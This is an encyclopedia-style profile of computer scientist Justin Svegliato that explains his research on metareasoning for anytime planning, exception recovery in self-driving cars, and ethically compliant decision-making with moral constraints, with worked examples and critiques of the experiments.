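# Justin Svegliato: doctoral work at UMass Amherst and research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

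## Education and the research group at UMass Amherst

Justin Svegliato is a computer scientist who studies how robots and software agents make decisions with limited time and information. He graduated from Marist College in Poughkeepsie, New York, in 2014 and defended his doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass Amherst) in October 2021. In November 2021 he became a postdoctoral fellow under Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. He became a research scientist there in August 2023 and joined Microsoft as a senior research scientist in July 2024.

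Svegliato's home page is the main record of these dates. Its news list runs from April 2018 to July 2024 and covers jobs, awards and accepted papers, usually in one line each. The fullest account of the years before 2018 is *Programmed for Success* (Fishman, 2018), an alumni profile for Marist. Parts of the list can be checked against university news items, author notes on papers and the online bibliography *Justin Svegliato*, which includes at least 29 papers from 2013 to 2025. The staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell directs, also covers the Berkeley years.

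### Marist College and first publications

At Marist, Svegliato double-majored in computer science and philosophy, minored in mathematics, and graduated as valedictorian. According to his home page, he had a 4.0 grade average and a full technology scholarship from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In his second and third years, he wrote software as an intern at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The internship led to part-time consulting and then a job offer, and he spent two years at the bank after graduating. He told Fishman that he had wanted to try industry, and that the work, though challenging, had not changed his plan to become a professor.

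His first publication, from his student years, is about psychology experiments rather than robots. *Stimulus-response tests* (Matheus and Svegliato, 2013), presented at a conference in Paris in May 2013, describes a prototype tool for running these tests. A person sorts words or pictures into categories by pressing keys, and the computer records errors and response times, often in milliseconds. Researchers use the two measures to study automatic reactions that the person may not be aware of. The prototype also generated user IDs, assigned people to experimental groups, forwarded them to outside websites and exported the data.

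The bibliography lists nothing more until 2017, when Svegliato was already at UMass Amherst. He almost certainly entered the combined master's and doctoral programme there in 2016. According to Fishman, he spent two years at Goldman Sachs after his 2014 graduation, and the author note to Lee and Svegliato (2017), in *Celebrating the Past, Present, and Future of Computing*, lists him as a second-year doctoral student.

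That article reports on the fiftieth-anniversary celebration of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Svegliato and Timothy Lee, then a master's student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, attended as student scholars of a professional society for AI researchers. They wrote most about a panel on deep neural networks that included Russell. He compared deep learning with the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. That program needed exponentially more computation as problems grew, and Russell saw a similar need for exponentially more data in deep learning. Lee and Svegliato came away thinking that neural networks might be among the best tools available but that the larger breakthroughs were still to come. This view was common in 2017, and Svegliato's later work at Berkeley relies heavily on large neural networks.

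### Graduate study and awards

Svegliato received two NSF awards in April 2018. The first was a Graduate Research Fellowship, which UMass Amherst confirmed in *Nine Students Win National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowships*. The three-year fellowship then paid $34,000 a year to the student and $12,000 a year to the university. NSF chose 2,000 fellows from more than 12,000 applicants that year, and Svegliato was the only computer scientist among the nine winners from UMass Amherst. The second award was a grant on Robust Intelligence, which he received jointly with his doctoral adviser, Shlomo Zilberstein, according to his home page.

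Svegliato passed the candidacy exam, which is required between coursework and the dissertation, with distinction in December 2018. In January 2019 he was a finalist for the university's Distinguished Teaching Award in the teaching assistant category. Under the rules in UMass Amherst's *Distinguished Teaching Award*, current students can nominate any instructor, while faculty can nominate only graduate teaching assistants. Finalists then submit eight items, including a one-page teaching statement and a syllabus.

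Fishman's profile appeared in November 2018, in the middle of this run. At the time, Svegliato was also working with the carmaker Nissan on models that help a self-driving car decide when to yield at an intersection, stop for a pedestrian or change lanes. He said he might found a robotics company but thought he was more likely to become a professor, and he named two Marist teachers, Alan Labouseur and James Snyder, as the people he wanted to be like. Labouseur had by then given feedback on at least one of Svegliato's research papers, according to the acknowledgements of a 2018 conference paper.

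### The Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab

Svegliato told Fishman that Zilberstein's research particularly attracted him when he was looking at graduate programmes. Zilberstein joined UMass Amherst as an assistant professor in 1993 and directs the Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab. His UMass Amherst home page lists fellowships of the two main professional societies in the field and the 2025 Autonomous Agents Research Award. The lab aims to build intelligent systems that work in real time, under uncertainty and with limited computing resources, according to UMass Amherst's *Resource-Bounded Reasoning Research Group*.

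Throughout its work, the lab asks what "rational" can mean for an agent without the knowledge or computing power to derive the best course of action, in the wording of UMass Amherst's faculty profile *Shlomo Zilberstein*. An agent is any system, such as a robot or a program, that takes in information and acts on it. The classical answer in economics and decision theory is that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value. That answer assumes that finding the action takes no time or effort, but a robot needs time to plan, and its surroundings can change in the meantime. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (1994), Zilberstein pointed out that planning for longer can make a robot perform worse, so a designer has to ask how much planning is right.

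Bounded rationality replaces the classical standard of rationality. A boundedly rational agent acts as well as possible given limited time, computing power and information. An agent still falls short of this standard if it stops at the first idea it finds when another second of thought would have improved the result enough to justify the delay.

### Planning as a Markov decision process

A robot that carries mail across an office with boxes on the floor shows where the costs come from. Researchers in this field usually describe its task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. An MDP has four parts:

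- states, the situations the robot can be in, such as each position on the floor;
- actions, such as moving forward or turning left;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, since wheels slip and people move boxes;
- rewards, numbers that score each step, for example 100 for delivering the mail, −100 for hitting a box and −1 for every step taken.

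A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. Unlike a fixed route, it covers every state, so a robot that someone nudges off course still has an instruction to follow. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose the short way to the mail room takes ten steps and carries a 20% risk of hitting a box, and the long way takes thirty steps with no risk. Counting all ten steps even if the robot hits a box, the short way is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 50 on average. The long way is worth 100 − 30 = 70, so the best policy is to take the long way. If someone clears away boxes and the risk falls to 5%, the short way is worth 80, and the policy should switch to it.

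Solving a whole MDP means doing this sum for all states together. Where the task ends at a goal, the value V of a state s under the best policy satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where R is the expected reward for the step, T is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the best a robot can do from here is the best combination of the reward for its next step and what it can expect from wherever that step leads. The equation is short but the number of states is not. With a thousand floor positions, ten battery levels and twenty doors that may each be open or shut, the mail robot already has more than ten billion.

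The model may also be wrong, which is the "knowledge" half of the lab's question. UMass Amherst's *Research* page includes a series by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Ece Kamar on negative side effects, the harms a robot causes because its model leaves something out. In one of their methods, the robot learns a penalty for such harms from human feedback or its own exploration. It still puts the assigned task first, but it may give up a set amount of expected reward, called slack, to avoid the harm.

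### Anytime algorithms and metareasoning

The lab's main tool for dealing with limited time is the anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. An anytime path planner, for example, produces a crude route almost at once and then keeps improving it. With metareasoning, which Svegliato described to Fishman as "reasoning about reasoning", the system itself decides when to interrupt the algorithm. In *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, a 2018 workshop paper, Svegliato and Zilberstein place metareasoning within bounded rationality, with an agent optimising its own decision-making so that it acts well in time.

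Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, also from 2018, set out the stopping problem in a form that goes back to earlier work in the field. The usefulness of an answer depends on its quality q and on the time t spent finding it. In many cases the two separate cleanly:

U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t),

where U_I is the value of the answer taken alone and U_C is the cost of the time. The right moment to stop is when U reaches its peak. The table works this through for the mail robot with invented numbers. Quality is the chance that the planned path avoids every box, and the last three columns give U for three different costs of a second's delay.

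| Planning time | Quality | U at 0.02 per second | U at 0.08 per second | U at 0.15 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 2 seconds | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 4 seconds | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

If the mail is urgent, the robot should stop planning after two seconds and accept a one-in-five risk of a collision. At a medium cost of time it should stop after three seconds, and when there is no hurry it should use all four. Svegliato and colleagues saw this pattern on a real wheeled robot in a room with boxes. The robot drove dangerously between the boxes when they set a high cost of time and avoided them entirely when they set a low one.

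A robot two seconds into planning has seen only the first two rows of the table, so it has to estimate how much the next second will improve the path. Svegliato described the lab's problem to Fishman as "When should a robot stop thinking and start making an actual decision?"

Zilberstein had worked on a harder version of the problem as a student. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Shlomo Zilberstein* entry, he received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1993 with Stuart Russell as his adviser and a dissertation titled *Operational Rationality Through Compilation of Anytime Algorithms*. The entry lists only three of Zilberstein's own students and omits Svegliato. Svegliato joined Russell in 2021, though Russell's having advised Zilberstein does not by itself explain how Svegliato came to the post.

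"Compilation" refers to building a large system out of several anytime parts. Suppose the mail robot has four seconds to divide between a program that interprets the camera image and a program that plans the path. More time on the image leaves less for the path, but a poor interpretation of the image also makes the path worse, so an even split may be a bad one. To find a good split, the designer needs a record of how well each part performs for a given amount of time and quality of input, which researchers call a conditional performance profile. The summary of an NSF project that Zilberstein began after moving to Amherst, as reproduced in the grants database Grantome, proposes to work out the combination before the system runs and then monitor it during operation, to get the most value from the system as a whole.

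When Svegliato arrived, researchers had two established ways of deciding when to stop a single anytime algorithm. Under fixed allocation, the system estimates the stopping time before the algorithm starts and doesn't revise it, which works when performance is predictable. Monitoring, which Zilberstein had developed with Russell and later with Eric Hansen, checks progress as the algorithm runs and revises the estimate, so it handles unpredictable performance better. Both normally needed a performance profile compiled in advance, often by solving more than a thousand example problems to completion. Svegliato and colleagues noted that this could take days or weeks for complex problems and had to be repeated after any change to the algorithm or the robot. The first metareasoning papers in Svegliato's doctoral research were meant to remove the need for this preparation.

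## Doctoral research on metareasoning, 2018 to 2022

Svegliato's first papers on metareasoning address the stopping problem without a performance profile. In the invented example below, a plan's value is 100 times its quality, minus 5 for every step of planning.

| Step | Quality | Value if the system stops here | Change from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 55 | +55 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 62 | +7 |
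| 3 | 0.78 | 63 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 60 | −3 |

It is best to stop planning after step 3, because a fourth step would add 2 points by improving the plan but subtract 5 for the step itself. To decide whether another step is worthwhile, Svegliato and his co-authors first used a forecast made during the run and later used a policy learned from experience.

### Predicting progress during the run

In the 2018 method, the system records the quality of its current answer about every tenth of a second and fits a curve to the record. The curve has the form

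f(x) = θ₁ g(x + θ₂) + θ₃,

where g is a fixed function, such as a logarithm or an arctangent, and the system chooses the three θ values that best match the qualities so far. Both functions rise quickly and then level off, as the quality of an anytime algorithm's answers usually does. The rest of the curve is the forecast, and the system refits it after every new observation. Svegliato and colleagues needed only a few lines of code for this. In their tests on route planning, the largest error in the forecast started below 21% and ended below 7%.

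They paired the forecast with two stopping rules. A myopic rule looks one step ahead and stops if the next answer is not worth the wait. A nonmyopic rule compares stopping now with the best moment anywhere on the forecast, and continues as long as

max over t′ of U(p(t′), t′) − U(q, t) > 0,

where q is the quality now, at time t, and p(t′) is the forecast quality at a later time t′. The rules agree when each step brings less improvement than the one before, as in the table. Suppose instead that quality at step 2 were only 0.62. The four values would then be 55, 52, 63 and 60. Even with a perfect forecast, the myopic rule would stop at step 1 with 55 points, while the nonmyopic rule would sit through the dip and collect 63.

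The main test was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. It compared the myopic and nonmyopic rules with two monitoring methods that Hansen and Zilberstein had published in 2001, both of which require a profile. On problems of 50 to 90 cities, the nonmyopic rule lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the best achievable value, while the older nonmyopic method lost 1.8% to 3.7%. The myopic rule lost 14% to 37%, less than the 34% to 57% lost by the older myopic method but still far too much for practical use.

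The new method also did better on job-shop scheduling, where a set of machines must process several jobs, and on assigning facilities to locations. Its margins were smaller on these problems, for example about 166 points against 163 on one assignment problem. They were much larger for a simulated robot planning safe paths. On a map of a small coal mine, the new nonmyopic rule scored 88 and the old one 56.

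Hansen and Zilberstein had proved their methods optimal, but a fitted curve was able to beat them because the proof assumes that the profile describes the algorithm exactly. In practice, a profile averages over many problems, sorts qualities and times into a small number of bins, and reflects the processor and memory conditions under which it was compiled. Svegliato and colleagues argued that a forecast from the current run avoids all three sources of error.

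The forecast uses a smooth curve, so it cannot predict sudden improvements. For example, a path planner may improve slowly for a while and then find a much safer route around the other side of an obstacle. The method also assumes that the system knows the exact penalty for delay and is uncertain only about the planner's progress. The test on a real robot covered four settings of the delay penalty on one map and included no competing method, so the evidence that the method beats older ones comes from benchmarks and simulation.

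### Learning when to stop

The curve-fitting method starts afresh on every problem, so a robot that has planned a thousand routes is no better at judging the next one. In *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2020), Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein instead used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. "Model-free" means the system does not need to know in advance how the quality of its answers will change. Svegliato and Zilberstein had tried an early version on one benchmark in their 2018 workshop paper.

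The method treats stopping as a Markov decision process. A state is a pair (q, t), the quality of the current answer and the time spent on it, and the only actions are to stop and to continue. The reward for continuing is the resulting change in value, and the reward for stopping is zero. In the invented example, the rewards are 55, 7, 1 and −3, as shown in the last column of the table. Their running total peaks at 63 at step 3, so a policy that maximizes total reward also stops at the right moment.

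One way to find this policy is Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the system's new and old estimates. Early in training the system also takes a random action one time in ten, because otherwise it would never learn what happens when it plans for longer than usual.

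Svegliato and colleagues tested Q-learning and a close relative, SARSA, storing the estimates either in a table with a separate entry for every state or with a Fourier basis, which represents them as a weighted sum of waves. With the Fourier basis, experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The figures below show what share of the best achievable value each method lost, from its best result to its worst across problem sizes or maps.

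| Method | Travelling salesman | Job-shop scheduling | Facility assignment | Robot paths (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a profile | 9.0–15.3% | 2.5–5.5% | 4.3–7.1% | 10.6–12.0% |
| Learning with a table | 8.6–26.4% | 14.4–18.3% | 3.4–4.4% | 3.6–6.7% |
| Learning with a Fourier basis | 2.3–6.8% | 1.4–2.8% | 0.4–1.2% | 2.3–3.4% |

Learning beat the older approach in every test only when it used the Fourier basis. When it used a table, it did far worse on job-shop scheduling and worse on nearly all the travelling salesman problems. The choice of representation therefore mattered at least as much as the switch from planning to learning.

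These percentages are not comparable with those from 2018. Hansen and Zilberstein's profile-based method lost 1.8% on 50-city problems in the 2018 paper and 11.4% in the 2020 paper, which suggests that the test conditions changed substantially. The 2020 experiments did not include the curve-fitting method, so they do not show which of Svegliato's two methods is better.

The learning method also needed practice problems, training on 5,000 of them, while the older method's profile took 2,000. But it can train while in use and doesn't have to solve each problem to completion. When the number of cities changed, it adapted within 1,000 problems, whereas the older method would have needed a new profile. At first, though, a robot using the learning method is as likely to stop planning as to continue, whatever the state of its plan. Svegliato and colleagues suggested giving it a better initial policy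 where safety is at stake.

They also proved that the best policy stops optimally if the current quality and time are enough to predict the next change in quality. They conceded that this condition may not hold. For example, two planners can have equally good answers after two seconds while one is about to improve and the other is stuck.

### Tuning a planner while it runs

A planner's settings, or hyperparameters, also affect how fast its answers improve. *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (2022) extended the learning approach so that the system both adjusts these settings during the run and decides when to stop. Abhinav Bhatia, a doctoral student at UMass Amherst, led the work. Svegliato, one of his co-authors, had moved to Berkeley by the time the paper appeared.

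Their main example is anytime weighted A*, a search algorithm that builds paths step by step. At each point n it adds the cost of the path so far, g(n), to a weighted estimate of the remaining cost, h(n), and it continues from the point with the lowest total:

f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n).

Suppose one point has g = 2 and h = 8, and another has g = 9 and h = 3. With a weight of 1 on h, the totals are 10 and 12, so the search continues from the first point. With a weight of 3, the totals are 26 and 18, so it continues from the second, which looks closer to the goal. A higher weight tends to produce an answer sooner, but a rougher one.

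Twenty times before the deadline, the system either stops the search or continues it and moves the weight one place up or down a list from 1 to 5. A small neural network makes this choice using inputs that include the quality of the current answer, the time used, statistics on the paths still under consideration and the processor load. The additional inputs are meant to help distinguish the two planners that look alike from outside. To switch weights mid-search, the program must keep its candidates sorted for every weight at once, which added less than 1% to the running time.

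Bhatia and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four kinds of problem and tested each network on 1,000 new examples. The problems were a 15-tile sliding puzzle, a variant in which moving some tiles carries a higher penalty, travelling salesman tours of 25 to 35 cities, and navigation on a large grid with obstacles. The best conventional setting was a weight of 4 for the puzzle variant, a weight of 5 for the grid, and a weight that fell after each solution for the other two. When the networks could only adjust the weight, they beat the best conventional setting on both puzzles and roughly matched it on the tours and the grid. When they could also stop early, they did better on all four.

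Some of that last gain has little to do with tuning. Every conventional setting in the comparison ran until the deadline, even though delay was penalized, so a fixed weight with a good stopping rule might have achieved part of the same gain. The comparison also left out a simpler method, published by Bhatia, Svegliato and Zilberstein in 2021, that adjusts the weight at random.

A second experiment isolated the effect of tuning by not penalizing time used before the deadline. It used RRT*, a planner that samples random points on a map and grows a tree of possible paths towards the goal. The network controlled how far the tree could grow at each sample and where on the map samples came from. After 1,000 samples, average path quality was about 0.73, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for two fixed settings. Bhatia and colleagues observed that the network first directed samples to the edge of the tree,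 which helped the tree reach the goal, and then to the area around the first complete path.

The same network design worked for both planners, which supports the claim that the approach is general. Each new kind of problem still needs several hours of training, and someone has to choose the inputs that describe the planner's internal state. Neither experiment used a physical robot.

### Recovering from unexpected events

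*Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019), by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, applied metareasoning to plans that can fail because the model behind them leaves something out. For example, a navigation model that covers only roads and intersections has no instruction for a garbage truck blocking the lane. The work received funding from Nissan, and one co-author was at the company's Silicon Valley laboratory.

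Their system has a regular process for the normal task and a set of exception handlers, each for one type of trouble. The difficulty is that the system cannot be sure what kind of trouble it is in. Researchers model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not see the true state and instead keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. After each action a and observation ω, it updates the belief b:

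b′(s′) = η O(a, s′, ω) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where T is the transition probability, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and η makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose a self-driving car meets a stationary van that is equally likely to be parked or making a delivery. The car waits briefly, and the van doesn't move. A parked van would stay still with probability 0.9 and a delivery van with probability 0.3, so the probability that the van is parked rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. The system may then pass the van, or wait or edge forward to learn more. If no handler fits, it hands control to the driver.

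The system uses four summaries of each handler: where the handler is likely to leave the car, which exception is likely to remain, the cost of running it, and what signal it is likely to return. It does not need a model of the handler's internal workings, which keeps the problem small. A single model of a route with 30 intersections and three types of obstacle would have 30 × 40³ states, almost two million, which was beyond the best solvers of the time.

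Svegliato and colleagues gave the car handlers for three types of obstacle. The car was to pass static obstacles, such as a parked car, cautiously pass dynamic ones that stop and go, and wait when it met erratic ones, such as an animal. The simulated route contained three obstacles of each type and three that no handler recognised.

| Help available | Share of time driving itself | Handovers to the driver | Route time |
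|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 51.4% | 12 | 750 seconds |
| Driver and static handler | 60.3% | 9 | 700 seconds |
| Driver, static and dynamic handlers | 72.0% | 6 | 650 seconds |
| Driver and all three handlers | 84.3% | 3 | 600 seconds |

Without any handlers, the car could not get past any of the 12 obstacles. Each added handler removed exactly three handovers and about 50 seconds. This regularity shows that the handlers worked as designed, but it also means that the final 84.3% depends on the mix of obstacles and would be lower on a route with more unrecognised ones. The system also ran on a prototype car on a real road, where it dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian, but this demonstration did not measure how often it succeeded.

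People must build the handlers and their summaries by hand, and the system deals with only one exception at a time. Svegliato and colleagues proved that the car can get past every type of obstacle for which it has a handler. The proof assumes that the car can stop safely and wait until the obstacle no longer blocks the road, but waiting is little use if the obstacle is a car parked overnight.

### Separate safety processes

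Exception recovery suspends the main task while a handler runs. A later paper, *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, instead uses separate safety processes to monitor the robot, with real-time arbitration between them. Svegliato presented it at a robotics conference in 2022 with Connor Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, according to Zilberstein's online bibliography. Bhatia and colleagues cite it, alongside the exception-recovery work, as an example of one process monitoring and controlling another.

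Arbitration is necessary because safety concerns can conflict. On rough ground, for example, a process that monitors the risk of tipping over may recommend slowing down while another that monitors for a low battery recommends reaching the charger quickly. Keeping the processes separate lets a designer add a new concern without rebuilding the model of the main task. But, as with exception handlers, they protect the robot only against hazards that someone thought to include.

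### Dissertation

In July 2020, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted a paper by Svegliato for its doctoral consortium, where students present research in progress. The paper outlined his dissertation on metareasoning, which he defended in October 2021. He describes the dissertation as introducing techniques for monitoring and controlling the planning and execution processes that make up an intelligent agent. Workshops accepted early versions of the papers on safety processes and on tuning planners in May and June 2021, before his defence, but the conference versions came out after he moved to Berkeley.

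## Joint work on ethical and competence-aware systems

During his doctorate, Svegliato also worked with other members of Zilberstein's lab on limits to what a robot may do. He and Samer Nashed worked on a project in which a developer states moral limits before the robot starts planning. In the other project, which Connor Basich led, a robot learns from people how much it may do without their help. Both projects keep the limits separate from the task, and the robot looks for the best policy within those limits.

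### Moral limits as constraints

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes a general method for building moral limits into a planner. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at the AI conference AAAI, according to UMass Amherst's *Research* page.

A simpler method is to edit the reward, for example by taking points from a self-driving car whenever it speeds. Svegliato and colleagues argued against this because a small change to the reward can cause a large and unexpected change in behaviour. They also argued that a single reward forces the developer to put the task and the moral requirement in the same unit, for instance by deciding how many seconds of driving time a risk to a pedestrian is worth.

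In an invented example of the first problem, a road takes 60 seconds at high speed and 80 seconds at normal speed, and the developer will accept high speed on at most a quarter of trips. The car always speeds if the penalty for speeding is 19 seconds, and never does if it is 21. At exactly 20 seconds, the two speeds are equally good, so no penalty reliably produces the behaviour the developer wants.

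An ethically compliant autonomous system has three separate parts instead. The decision-making model, usually an MDP, describes the task and contains nothing about ethics. The ethical context holds the morally relevant information, such as which situations are off limits. The moral principle ρ is a function that classes each policy π as moral or immoral. The system then solves

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

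where V(π) is the value of the policy for the task. Because the principle applies to a whole policy, the system looks ahead. Some earlier robots used an "ethical governor", which approves or blocks each action as it comes up. A governor could let a car turn onto a road where every remaining option is bad.

Obeying the principle may make the robot worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the price of morality and define it as the largest gap, over all states, between the values of the best policy and the best moral policy. If no policy satisfies the principle, they wrote, the developer should reconsider the moral implications of the system, and may change the model or, if it is safe, the ethical context.

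### Solving for the best moral policy

Svegliato and colleagues find the best moral policy with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. Without ethics, the program is

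maximise Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′,

with no μ below zero. Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later steps. The constraint keeps the counts consistent, since a system can only act in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there.

The moral principle adds a further constraint on μ. In the road example, the two occupancy measures must add up to 1, and the measure for high speed may not exceed 0.25. The solution is to speed on a quarter of trips, for an average of 75 seconds per trip and a price of morality of 15 seconds.

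Svegliato and colleagues sketched a proof that any moral principle can be written as a constraint on μ. The program stays linear only if that constraint is linear, as it is for the three theories they implemented. They expected that utilitarianism and Kantianism might need nonlinear constraints, which generally make a problem harder to solve.

### Three moral theories in a self-driving car

The test case was a simulated car crossing a city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road, the car meets heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2, and it then drives at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. With no ethical framework, it takes the shortest route and speeds all the way.

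Divine command theory holds that an action is wrong if a divine entity forbids it. In the simplified version, the developer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering one:

T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f.

For the car, the forbidden states are driving at high speed and, in a stricter setting, driving at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic.

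Under the theory of prima facie duties, people have several basic duties that can conflict. The developer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance τ. The car has a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by driving very slowly on an empty road, and a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by driving too fast for the conditions. Neglecting careful operation carries the higher penalty. The developer must still weigh the duties against each other numerically, but not against driving time.

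Under virtue ethics, the right action is what a virtuous person would do in the same situation. Here the developer supplies examples of good driving, and the car may take an action in a given state only if an example contains that action in that state. The cautious examples show driving at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. A second set shows driving that avoids highways and places crowded with students.

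The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics. Reward in this model is driving time, so the figures show roughly how much longer each trip takes.

| Framework and setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command, no high speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine command, stricter setting | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
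| Prima facie duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Virtue ethics, cautious examples | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Virtue ethics, both sets of examples | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The price ranges from 7.15% to 94.43%, and both extremes occur on the second trip. Avoiding highways and crowded places nearly doubles the cost of that trip but adds little to the third, so a developer cannot judge a rule's price from one trip.

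Two other results in the table show how much the encoding matters. The stricter divine command setting and the cautious version of virtue ethics come from very different moral theories, but they have identical prices because both lead the car to drive at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. The last row fits poorly with the formal definition of the virtue framework, under which extra examples can only permit more actions and so cannot raise the price. The experiment presumably used examples in which the car both drove cautiously and stayed away from the places to avoid.

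Svegliato and colleagues acknowledged that their frameworks may miss nuances of the theories and encouraged others to build richer frameworks. They ran all the experiments with their open-source library Morality.js, which includes a grid world where users can compare a robot's path with and without an ethical framework.

### The user study and the ethics statement

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether the method helps developers. They recruited seven planning and robotics experts who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each expert received a working model of the car and had to make it meet the same requirements twice, once by editing the reward and once by filling in the ethical context for prima facie duties, in random order. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive fast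 in heavy traffic.

Every policy that the experts built with the framework met the requirements and was as fast as those requirements allowed. Most of the policies from edited rewards either broke the limit and were faster, or stayed within it and were slower than necessary. The mean development time was 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes with edited rewards.

With seven participants, the difference in time is only suggestive. The difference in accuracy is more convincing because it has a mathematical explanation, but the task also favoured the framework. A tolerance can express exactly a limit of one violation on average, whereas a penalty, as in the road example, tends to prevent either all violations or none. A requirement such as "never enter this street" would have been easier to meet by editing the reward. The study also gave the experts their moral requirements, so it did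 not test the harder work of deciding what a car ought to do.

In the paper's ethics statement, Svegliato and colleagues stressed that meeting the formal definition does not guarantee ethical behaviour in the real world, because a system is only as good as its model, framework and context. They wanted developers to document a system's moral requirements and their limits before deployment. If a car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife, for example, developers should state this in the owner's manual. They also called for continual feedback from a range of stakeholders, and suggested that a system might settle some conflicts between stakeholders by satisfying several moral principles at once. They warned developers against choosing an ethical theory because it is easy to implement.

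### Moral communities and partial observability

In the driving example, pedestrians appear only as light or heavy traffic, so the car has no model of what happens to any particular person. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, a 2021 conference paper by Nashed (first author), Svegliato and Zilberstein, extended the method to ethical theories that need such a model. A moral community is the set of individuals whose welfare counts in a decision. Nashed and colleagues argued that every ethical robot has one, whether or not its developers realise it. For instance, a duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may overlook cyclists and construction workers. Developers who have to list the community's members are less likely to forget someone.

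They defined three frameworks, each with a tolerance τ:

- act utilitarianism, under which the total expected value for everyone else must be within τ of the highest total the robot could achieve;
- the Golden Rule, under which no other individual may lose more than τ in expected value;
- the veil of ignorance, based on John Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own position, under which the robot's prospects may differ by at most τ from those of others in the same situation once certain facts, such as who has right of way, are hidden.

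Suppose a manoeuvre costs one driver 3 points and gains four others 1 point each, while waiting changes nothing. The utilitarian framework permits the manoeuvre because the total rises by 1, but the Golden Rule forbids it at any tolerance below 3.

Nashed and colleagues compared the frameworks on a simulated road where two lanes merge into one. A car with right of way can let another car in or continue. A car loses one point for each time step before it merges. Without ethics, the car with right of way always continues. The table gives the tolerances at which each type of policy appeared.

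| Framework | No acceptable policy | Always lets others in | Depends on the situation | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.50 | – | – | from 0.50 |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | below 1.69 | – | – | from 1.69 |

The tolerance therefore strongly affects which policies count as ethical. In the last two rows, a tiny increase takes the developer from having no acceptable policy to having the one a selfish car would follow. The veil of ignorance can produce policies in between, but only if the car sometimes acts at random. Nashed and colleagues conceded that predicting which policy a given principle will produce remains hard, but they still considered the method better than editing the reward. A small change to a constraint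 can also have a large effect, which weakens the original argument that editing the reward is unpredictable.

The quality of the model also matters. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the car's model of how its moves affect others with uniform guesses, the utilitarian car always continued, regardless of the tolerance. Building good models requires knowledge that AI researchers usually lack, and Nashed and colleagues recommended meeting with affected people rather than using crowdsourced surveys. Computation was less of an obstacle in their tests, where the planner needed less than a second with about 100 states per car and four other cars.

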